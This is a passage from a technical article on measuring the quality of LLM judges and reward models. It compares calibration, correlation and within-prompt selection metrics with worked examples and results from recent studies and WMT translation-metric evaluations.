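| TRACT judge before reinforcement learning | 1.103 | 0.632 | 0.622 |
| Standard REAL | 0.968 | 0.679 | 0.662 |
| Half as many samples per input | 0.943 | 0.672 | 0.650 |
| 100 times more weight on adjusting the ratings directly | 0.935 | 0.667 | 0.645 |

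The last two judges have lower errors than standard REAL but order the answers slightly less well. A developer who chose among the three by squared error would pick the one with the lowest correlation. But the differences are small and could come from chance variation between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues started from an untuned model instead, the extra weight on direct adjustment worsened both the error and the correlation. Another setting lowered the typical error to 0.928 with almost no change in correlation.

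Rewarding only exact matches was less successful, with a correlation that reached only 0.641 and collapsed as training continued. If the right rating is 5, a judge that outputs 5 gets the same exact-match reward whether it gave that rating a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, so the reward does nothing to preserve the difference. REAL's reward depends on these probabilities, which can distinguish two answers even when both are rated 5.

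### Better calibration, mixed results on order

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a reward model that gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Its loss is based on the probability that the chosen answer gets a strictly higher score than the rejected one:

P = Σ p₁(s) × P₂(score below s)

The sum runs over all scores s, where p₁(s) is the probability that the chosen answer gets score s, and P₂ is the probability that the rejected answer scores lower than s. If the chosen answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and the rejected answer always gets a 7, then P is 0.6. The 40% chance of a tie counts as a failure, so this loss directly discourages ties. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, it gave 1.1% to 2.1% better results than the Bradley–Terry loss.

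The researchers also trained a version on answers labelled "good", "normal" or "bad". This training moves scores towards 7–9 for good answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. To test calibration, they grouped the model's scores into the same three levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. Accuracy here appears to mean the share of answers that the model put in the right group.

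| 32-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Both measures improved, but the model may not have learned to state its confidence more carefully. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 96% before training, 92% with OPRM and 96% with the quality labels. The model trained with the quality labels would then be about as confident as the original, and better calibrated only because it was right more often.

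The quality labels did not always help the model choose between two answers to the same prompt. RewardBench tests this choice directly, while in the correctness part of PPE, another benchmark, the model chooses among 32 answers.

| Model size (parameters) | RewardBench, without → with quality labels | PPE correctness, without → with quality labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.3 → 62.4 |
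| 14 billion | 89.3 → 87.3 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| 32 billion | 91.3 → 88.9 | 66.1 → 67.3 |
| 72 billion | 89.3 → 89.1 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, ECE fell by half while accuracy on RewardBench pairs fell by 2.4 points. Its score on PPE rose, so the better calibration did not come with a general loss in its ability to choose between responses. Nearly all of the loss was in RewardBench's reasoning category, where scores fell by 6 to 12 points across the four model sizes. The researchers suspect noise in the quality labels, which came mainly from GPT-4o, and say these labels work better for tasks with checkable answers. But the reasoning category consists of maths and coding problems, which usually have checkable answers, so the drop remains unexplained.

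When six human experts labelled role-playing conversations instead, adding the quality labels improved every measure of how well models chose between answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these conversations and general data ranked a good answer first 55.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. The researchers did not report calibration for this test.

The improvements in ranking also depended on using fractional scores. Replacing OPRM's average score with its most likely score lowered its results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties.

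### Do better reward models have better calibration?

Thies and colleagues compared calibration and accuracy across many reward models on RewardBench 2. Each model scored four answers to a prompt, and the researchers converted the rewards into probabilities that each answer was the best:

P(answer i is best) = e^rᵢ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

Thies and colleagues then ranked the models by ECE and by accuracy. The two rankings were strongly but not perfectly correlated. They agreed most for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and least for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, whereas one small error can ruin a maths answer, so confidence tracks correctness less well there.

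Some of this correlation may be automatic. Suppose two overconfident models both have an average confidence of 95%. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, their ECEs will be about 25 and 10 percentage points. The more accurate model looks better calibrated even though both are equally confident. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by a positive constant, on the other hand, can change its ECE but not its accuracy. The comparison shows that good calibration and good discrimination often occur together, but it cannot show what happens to one when training improves the other.

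### Training can bring out information the model already has

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, measured a judge's confidence before and after training and used AUC to test how well it separated the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. This differs from separating good answers from bad ones, because a judge can be correctly confident that an answer is bad.

The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3 model on two tasks. In a private auditing task, the judge labelled cases "critical" or "non-critical". In the other, it predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: by asking the judge how confident it was, by taking the probability it gave to its verdict, and by examining its internal activations. For the third, they used labelled examples to find how activations for right and wrong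 verdicts differed on average, then checked which pattern a new case resembled more. The table gives the AUC before and after supervised fine-tuning.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Stated confidence | Probability of the verdict | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing, 8 billion | 0.649 → 0.497 | 0.593 → 0.857 | 0.812 → 0.867 |
| Auditing, 14 billion | 0.618 → 0.747 | 0.628 → 0.866 | 0.831 → 0.869 |
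| Preferences, 8 billion | 0.572 → 0.532 | 0.636 → 0.732 | 0.710 → 0.726 |
| Preferences, 14 billion | 0.595 → 0.532 | 0.710 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.736 |

The verdict probabilities became more informative in all four cases, while the activations changed much less. Apparently, much of the information was already in the model before training, and fine-tuning made it available in the output. This fits what Xie and colleagues found with their probe.

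Before training, the larger auditing judge gave nearly every case the same verdict. When a judge always gives the same verdict, it is right on every case in one class and wrong on every case in the other, so separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones is the same as separating the two classes. The judge's activations could therefore already distinguish critical from non-critical cases fairly well, with an AUC of roughly 0.83, although its verdicts hardly distinguished them.

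Stated confidence became less informative in three of the four cases, with its AUC ending close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who looked only at stated confidence would conclude that training had damaged the judge, while the verdict probabilities suggest that it had improved. The before and after figures also describe different sets of verdicts, since training changed which cases the judge got right. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values.

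A further round of training on preference pairs changed the AUC of the verdict probabilities and activations by at most 0.005. By this measure, discrimination had levelled off after the initial fine-tuning.

### Rewarding calibration in reinforcement learning

Developers can also reward a judge for stating its confidence accurately. The simplest reward is the negative Brier score, which allows a judge to gain calibration at the expense of resolution. Adding a point for each correct verdict makes that trade less attractive:

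reward = correct − (p − correct)²

Here p is the judge's confidence in its verdict, and "correct" is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong. If the verdict's true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². This is highest when the judge states p = q, and it also grows as the judge's verdicts become more accurate.

Judge A is right 70% of the time and states a confidence of 0.9, so its average reward is 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45. Judge B is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.6, so its average reward is 0.36. Judge B has the better Brier score, but Judge A has the higher combined reward.

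A judge rewarded only on the Brier score might also learn to give the base rate every time. This is the best a judge can do without distinguishing between answers, and it can quickly improve an overconfident judge's score. GRPO could then get stuck, because if every output for an input gives the same probability, every reward is the same and the judge has nothing to learn from. This follows from how the algorithm works, but the training studies above do not report a judge collapsing to the base rate. The closest case is the loss of correlation in Zhang and colleagues' exact-match experiment, which used a different reward.

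Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge with separate rewards for ordering answers correctly and for scoring them accurately. The judge reads two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them on a scale that does not allow ties. It earns 4 points for preferring the right answer and loses points according to how far its scores and ranking are from the labels. The researchers call this penalty "calibration", although it measures the size of the errors instead of comparing probabilities with outcomes. They used 262,834 training examples, mostly in Indian languages, and another AI model provided the preference labels for the Indian-language pairs.

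In 78% of GRPO groups, all of the judge's attempts preferred the same answer. Every attempt in such a group got the same reward for choosing correctly, so their total rewards could differ only in the smaller terms, chiefly the calibration penalty. Training on most groups therefore taught the judge how large its scores should be, but little about which answer was better.

This may help explain the result. Raj and colleagues report that calibration continued to improve during training but accuracy did not. They also added a reward for using each rank about as often as the labels did. The mismatch between the two distributions, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.327 to 0.083 without lowering accuracy. But a judge could match the distribution perfectly and still assign the ranks to the wrong pairs, so this improvement is not evidence of better discrimination.

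The researchers kept the judge from step 100 because later versions were worse on both calibration and accuracy. They do not publish the accuracy curve or the starting model's benchmark scores, so the total gain in discrimination is unknown. They describe a plateau in accuracy followed by a decline in both measures, with no sign that accuracy fell as calibration improved.

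## Why can a judge look good overall and still fail to choose between answers to one prompt?

Suppose a test set contains 100 answers to an easy prompt, 90 of them good, and 100 answers to a hard prompt, 10 of them good. A judge gives a score of 0.9 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one.

Both scores match the actual shares of good answers, so REL is 0. Each share is 0.4 away from the base rate of 0.5, so RES is 0.4² = 0.16, four times Judge A's. The Brier score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. A good answer outscores a bad one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with it with probability 0.18, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

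These figures are excellent, but the judge gives the same score to every answer to a prompt, so a best-of-n system that used it would pick at random.

Another judge's scores don't depend on how hard the prompt is. On both prompts, it scores 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones at 0.8, and the rest at 0.2. The last column of the table shows how often each judge picks the good answer when given one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, with ties settled by a coin toss.

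| | REL | RES | Brier | AUC | Correct choices within a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-only judge | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Answer judge | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |

If an optimizer turned the answer judge into the prompt-only judge, its RES, Brier score and AUC would all improve, but it could no longer choose between answers to the same prompt. A developer who checks for this loss by calculating RES over a whole test set can therefore miss it.

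### Splitting resolution by prompt

Within-prompt resolution leaves out the differences between prompts. To calculate it, take the answers to one prompt, group them by score and find the share of good answers in each group. The variance of those shares around the prompt's own share of good answers is the resolution for that prompt, and the average over all prompts is the within-prompt resolution. With X for the prompt and S for the score:

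within-prompt RES = E[Var(P(good | X, S) | X)]

The law of total variance connects this to the differences between prompts. It states that the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Here the quantity is P(good | X, S), the chance that an answer is good given its prompt and its score, and the groups are the prompts. Its average over the answers to one prompt is P(good | X), so

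Var(P(good | X, S)) = Var(P(good | X)) + E[Var(P(good | X, S) | X)]

The left side is the resolution available to someone who knows both the prompt and the score. On the right, Var(P(good | X)) measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty, and in the example it is 0.16 for any judge. The last term is the within-prompt resolution, which is 0 for the prompt-only judge and about 0.015 for the answer judge. UNC likewise splits into 0.16 between prompts and 0.09 within them, so no judge's within-prompt resolution can exceed 0.09 on this test set.

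The usual RES is lower than the left side whenever a score means different things on different prompts. Among answers that the answer judge scored 0.8, 97% are good on the easy prompt but only 31% on the hard one. Pooling the prompts replaces both figures with 80%, which costs 0.085:

RES = 0.16 + 0.015 − 0.085 = 0.09

A judge can increase its resolution (RES) by giving higher scores to all answers to easy prompts, without learning which answer to a given prompt is better.

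Within-prompt resolution is hard to estimate from a few answers per prompt. If four answers get four different scores, each score group contains one answer, so its share of good answers is either 0 or 1. The estimate is then as high as it can be, even if the judge assigned the scores at random. Like RES, within-prompt resolution also doesn't show whether better answers get higher scores. Correlations and counts of correct choices are more practical with small sets of candidates.

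### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four ordinary answers. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. Each answer had a judge's score from 0 to 100 and a reference label between 0 and 1.

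The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all answers. Within prompts, it was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30). Landesberg calculated the within-prompt correlation after subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels.

Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. These shares determine how the two kinds of agreement combine:

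overall r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The square roots are about 0.77 and 0.22. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06 to the overall correlation, and agreement about which prompts get good answers contributes the remaining 0.41. A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average label would have an overall correlation of √0.81 = 0.90 but could not choose between answers to the same prompt.

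Landesberg proves that the overall correlation does not determine how well a judge selects answers. With these variance shares, an overall correlation of 0.47 is compatible with any within-prompt correlation from 0 to 1. If an optimizer raised the between-prompt correlation (r_between) from its implied value of about 0.53 to 0.70 and cut the within-prompt correlation (r_within) from 0.27 to 0.10, the overall correlation would rise from 0.47 to 0.56.

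Recovery measures selection directly. It is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

If the best of four answers has an average label of 0.90 and a random one has 0.74, a judge whose picks average 0.78 gains 0.04 of the possible 0.16 over random choice, a recovery of 25%. The judge in the study recovered 21.0% (interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

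If scores and labels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and no two answers tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r. An answer with score s then has an expected label of r × s. If the highest of n scores averages m, the judge's pick has an average label of r × m. Perfect selection would average m, so recovery is r. Under these assumptions, the judge in the study would have a recovery of 27%. Ties probably explain much of why its actual recovery was lower.

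The judge gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt, while the labels tied on only 16.1%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score. Even when the best answer was among them, picking one at random would find it at most half the time, and less often when three or four answers tied.

Ties occur mainly because the judge tends to give answers to one prompt the same one or two scores. Having only about 20 different scores overall is a smaller problem, since rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in Landesberg's simulation reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five separate scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties did little to improve the choice.

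### Other judges and other prompts

Five other judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
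| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Every judge had a higher overall correlation than within-prompt correlation. Recovery was within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the idealized formula predicts.

The overall correlation still ranked all five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger model tends to be better both at recognizing hard prompts and at comparing answers, so an overall measure can be good enough for choosing between very different models. It is riskier for comparing versions of one judge, because an optimizer keeps any change that raises the measure, even if the change only improves agreement about prompts.

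Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful in this setting at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because the same analysis gives 0.17 as the correlation needed for 25% recovery, yet the main judge had 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations was smaller on maths problems from PPE, the benchmark on which OPRM chose among 32 answers. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. Only 30% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts, so recognizing hard problems could raise a judge's overall correlation less. These labels record whether each answer was correct, so the gap can also arise when the labels are not quality ratings from a model or a person.

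Best-of-n systems often sample all their candidates from one model. Landesberg tried this with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery only 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few to show whether recovery in this setting is lower than 21%.

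### Recalibration left the choices almost unchanged

Landesberg also recalibrated the five judges' scores with isotonic regression, a method that never reverses the order of two answers. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points.

The within-prompt correlation rose by 10%, even though the order of the answers stayed the same apart from ties. This correlation depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so recalibration can raise it by spacing the scores better. A developer who uses it to check for better discrimination should also look at recovery or a rank-based measure.

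When the recalibration also accounted for answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points but sign agreement fell by 3.7 points. Sign agreement is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge and the labels prefer the same answer. Landesberg concludes that using length broke ties in ways unrelated to quality. That seems unlikely, because the system already broke ties at random, and replacing one arbitrary choice with another would not raise recovery. Sign agreement could have fallen because it now included many difficult pairs that had been ties.

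Another experiment found the opposite, poor calibration but some useful discrimination. Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score, to see whether the interval's width could show when to consult a stronger judge. The intervals contained the correct value only 74% of the time, but their width correlated at 0.26 with how much a perfect choice would have improved on the judge's pick. The difference between the two highest scores was nearly always zero, so it had almost no correlation with that improvement.

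### Easy comparisons inflate the results

Each prompt in the main study also had a fifth answer, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Including these answers changed the results dramatically:

| | Overall correlation | Sign agreement | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answers only | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With unhelpful answers | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge agreed with the labels on 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, but it was no better at comparing ordinary answers. Landesberg could raise the overall correlation to as high as 0.89 by varying the share of easy pairs.

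A judge can score well on comparisons within a single prompt and still be unable to choose between similar answers. Suppose four ordinary answers have an average label of 0.80, the best of them has 0.90, and a fifth, terrible answer has 0.10. A random pick from all five averages 0.66. A judge that rejects the terrible answer and picks at random from the others averages 0.80, so its recovery is (0.80 − 0.66) / (0.90 − 0.66) = 58%. Without the fifth answer, its recovery would be zero, because it would be picking at random. Developers therefore need test candidates that are about as similar to each other as the ones the judge will compare in use.

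### Comparing answers directly

If ties hide differences that a model can detect, asking it to compare two answers directly might reveal them. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with a prompt that allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 pairs the separate scores had tied although the labels favoured one answer. The direct comparison nearly always chose one of the two, and it was right 78.5% of the time. (The sample included 500 easy pairs, which raised the results for both methods.)

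The advantage disappeared when the judge had to choose among four answers, which takes more comparisons. In a stricter test, the same model either scored the four answers separately or compared all six pairs. Landesberg also simulated using only four of the six comparisons, to bring the amount of computation closer to that of separate scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
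| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Separate scores did better even though the six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. But the samples are small, and four comparisons did slightly better than six for both judges, which suggests that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

For translation, comparing candidates directly has worked better than scoring each one separately. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models compare every pair of candidate translations and kept the one with the most votes. They report a very clear improvement over scoring each translation separately and picking the highest. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR*, trained a model to predict how much better one translation is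 than another, and it outperformed closely matched models that score one translation at a time.

### Who wrote the labels?

Landesberg calls the reference labels in the main study an "oracle", but they do not appear to be human ratings. They come from an earlier project, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, the same five sources of answers, and GPT-5 scores as labels. The main results therefore measure agreement with another model. GPT-5.2's high correlations in the five-judge test may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

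The labels also contain random noise, because GPT-5 scored each answer only once, at a setting that makes its output vary between runs. Averaging over a prompt's answers cancels some of this noise, so the noise lowers the within-prompt correlation more than the overall one. If noise made up half of the within-prompt variance in the labels, removing it would raise the within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to about 0.38, but the overall correlation only from 0.47 to about 0.50. Noise also lowers recovery, because it sometimes gives the highest label to an answer that isn't the best. The true gap between the two correlations is probably smaller than the reported one.

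It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 that, according to Landesberg and Narayan, wrote the labels, but the judge in the earlier project was GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. A correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for two sets of scores from one model, and GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery of 79.8% in the stricter test. In another of Landesberg's tests, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations close to the main results, 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, but its recovery was only 2%.

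The main scores may therefore have come from GPT-4.1-nano. If so, part of the jump from 21% to 61% recovery would come from switching to a stronger model, not from comparing answers directly. That would help explain why the advantage disappeared when the same model did both the scoring and the comparing. The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation would remain whichever model gave the scores.

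### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

Translation researchers have faced the same problem for years. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest for automatic metrics (programs that score translations) and compares each metric's scores with human ratings. A source text corresponds to a prompt, and its translations by different systems correspond to the candidate answers.

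*Ties Matter* (2023) describes three ways to calculate the correlation between a metric and the human ratings:

- Without grouping, researchers correlate all the scores at once.
- Grouping by item means correlating the scores for translations of one source text, then averaging over texts.
- Grouping by system means correlating the scores for one system's translations, then averaging over systems.

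Only grouping by item tests whether a metric can choose between translations of the same text. With the other two, a metric can also score well by predicting which texts are hard to translate.

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) exposed this weakness with "sentinel" metrics, which lack information needed to judge a translation. One sentinel uses only the source text, and another uses only the reference translation, a correct version used for comparison. Neither uses the translation being scored, so each gives every translation of a text the same score, just as the prompt-only judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score. Their scores can still correlate with human ratings over a whole test set, because some texts are harder to translate than others. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*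 (2024) summarizes the finding as showing that correlation can be unfair when it is computed without grouping or with grouping by system.

The 2024 contest included the sentinels to check its own methods. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) also uses them to compare methods of ranking metrics. Nobody knows the true ranking, but the sentinels should come near the bottom, so a method that places them high is suspect.

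A third sentinel scores translations without the source text, so it can detect clumsy wording but not whether the meaning is right. Its scores differ between translations of the same text, so grouping by item does not reduce its correlation to zero. An equivalent LLM judge would score answers without the question. It could discriminate somewhat between answers to one prompt by preferring well-written ones, without checking whether they address the question.

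WMT has changed its approach to grouping several times:

| Contest | How it compared scores for individual texts |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2021 | Usually grouped by item |
| 2021 | No grouping |
| 2022 | All three methods |
| 2023–2025 | Share of translation pairs in the right order, grouped by item |
| 2026 | Correlation of score differences between translations of the same text |

*Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) describes a method that calculates accuracy over all pairs of translations of one text and then averages over texts. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 contest for speech translation, also groups translations by source to measure how well a metric selects the best one.

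The main WMT contest in 2026 used a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026). Suppose people rate two translations of a text 90 and 70, and a metric gives them 80 and 75. The human difference is 20 and the metric's is 5. The measure pools these differences from all texts and calculates one correlation between the human differences and the metric's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore classifies it as a method without grouping, although each difference is between two translations of the same text.

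Taking differences between scores for the same text removes anything that raises or lowers them all equally, so recognizing hard texts doesn't improve a metric's correlation. But large differences affect this kind of correlation more than small ones. A metric could therefore do well by detecting a few terrible translations, much as the judge in Landesberg's study did well when the test included deliberately unhelpful answers.

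## Which metrics hide the loss, and which expose it?

To compare metrics fairly, we can apply them all to the same judges, whose faults we know in advance. Suppose seven such judges score the same test set. Half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of their answers good, and half are hard, with 10% good.

- Judge A gives 0.9 to 70% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, on easy and hard prompts alike. It gives 0.1 to the rest.
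- Recalibrated Judge A gives 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.1.
- Judge B gives 0.6 to 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, and 0.4 to the rest.
- The constant judge gives every answer 0.5.
- The prompt-only judge gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one.
- The random judge draws its scores from the human distribution. Half of the labels are 1 and half are 0, so it gives each answer a 1 or a 0 by tossing a coin.
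- The reversed judge gives 0.1 where Judge A gives 0.9, and 0.9 where Judge A gives 0.1.

Judge A is the best of these judges at choosing between answers to the same prompt, and recalibration doesn't change its choices. A metric is therefore misleading if one of the last five judges does at least as well on it as Judge A, or if recalibrated Judge A does worse on it than the original. The table shows these misleading results in bold. Lower is better for the errors, the distance between distributions and the tie rate, and higher is better for everything else. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

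| Metric | A | A, recalibrated | B | Constant | Prompt-only | Random | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, exact match | 70% | 70% | 60% | 50% | **90%** | 50% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% | 50% | **90%** | 50% | 30% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | **0.80** | 0 | −0.40 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.34 | **0.42** | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.18** | 0.50 | 0.66 |
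| Mean squared error (Brier) | 0.25 | 0.21 | **0.24** | **0.25** | **0.09** | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Log loss, bits | 1.10 | 0.88 | **0.97** | **1.00** | **0.47** | infinite | 2.37 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| REL | 0.04 | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| RES | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | **0.16** | 0 | **0.04** |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
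| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | undefined | **0.80** | 0 | −0.40 |
| Distance between score distributions | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.10** | **0** | **0.10** |
| Score spread (standard deviation) | 0.40 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0 | **0.40** | **0.50** | **0.40** |
| Tie rate, same prompt | 55% | 55% | **51%** | 100% | 100% | **50%** | **55%** |
| Pairwise accuracy, same prompt, ties dropped | 84% | 84% | 69% | undefined | undefined | 50% | 16% |
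| Pairwise accuracy, same prompt, ties count half | 70% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Top-1 accuracy, best of two | 53.6% | 53.6% | 51.8% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| Recovery, best of two | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −40% |

Only the last four rows contain no wrong verdict, and all four compare answers to the same prompt. Every metric that pools answers across prompts gives the prompt-only judge a score at least as good as Judge A's.

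Top-1 accuracy here is the share of prompts for which the judge's pick is good. The judges' scores look alike because the choice matters only when one answer is good and the other is bad, which happens for 18% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would reach only 59%. Recovery, a judge's gain as a share of the possible gain, shows the difference between Judges A and B much more clearly. With four candidates instead of two, their recoveries would be 37% and 18%.

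### Accuracy, exact match and kappa

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the label. With only two labels, it is the same as exact match. It fell from 70% to 60% between Judge A and Judge B, so it would have exposed that loss. But accuracy depends on the threshold. If we halved all of Judge A's scores, every answer would fall below the 0.5 threshold and accuracy would drop to 50%, although the judge would still rank the answers as before.

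Longer rating scales make this problem worse. The harsh judge described earlier gives 1, 2, 2 and 3 to answers that people rated 2, 3, 3 and 4. It puts the answers in the right order but has an exact-match rate of 0%, while a judge that gives every answer a 3 matches half of the human ratings.

The formula for Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

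For the harsh judge, expected agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.33. The constant judge's kappa is 0. Both measures therefore score the constant judge higher, even though it cannot tell the answers apart and the harsh judge's correlation with the human ratings is 1.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, first by correlation and then by kappa. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those passed the second test, which compared their kappa with the agreement among people. The kappa test guards against judges that rank answers in the same order as humans but give the wrong ratings. However, a low kappa does not show whether a judge needs recalibration or has trouble telling answers apart, so a developer who discards the other nine may lose some useful judges.

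### When most answers are good

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good. One judge passes everything. Another passes 90% of the good answers and rejects 60% of the bad ones. Medical researchers call these two rates sensitivity and specificity. (This sensitivity is a simple share, unlike the d′ of signal detection theory.)

The second judge passes 810 good answers and rejects 60 bad ones, so its accuracy is 87%. The judge that never rejects anything has an accuracy of 90%.

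| | Passes everything | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| F1 for good answers | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

F1 also favours the useless judge, because it leaves out the bad answers that a judge correctly rejects. It combines only the share of passed answers that are good and the share of good answers that are passed.

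Kappa ranks the two judges correctly. The second judge passes 85% of all answers, so expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.41. But kappa also changes with the share of good answers. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.50 if half of the answers were good and 0.09 if 99% were. A developer who compares kappa across test sets could mistake a difference in that share for a change in the judge.

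Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not depend on how common each class of answer is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges that measure how often a model does something, such as break a safety rule. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, and a higher F1. Its kappa, which we can calculate from the published counts, was also slightly higher, at 0.42 against 0.38. The first judge had higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.75.

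Under the usual bell-curve assumption, d′ is about 1.8 for the first judge and 1.6 for the second, so most of the gap in balanced accuracy comes from their different thresholds for reporting a violation. A developer might close much of the gap by adjusting the second judge's threshold.

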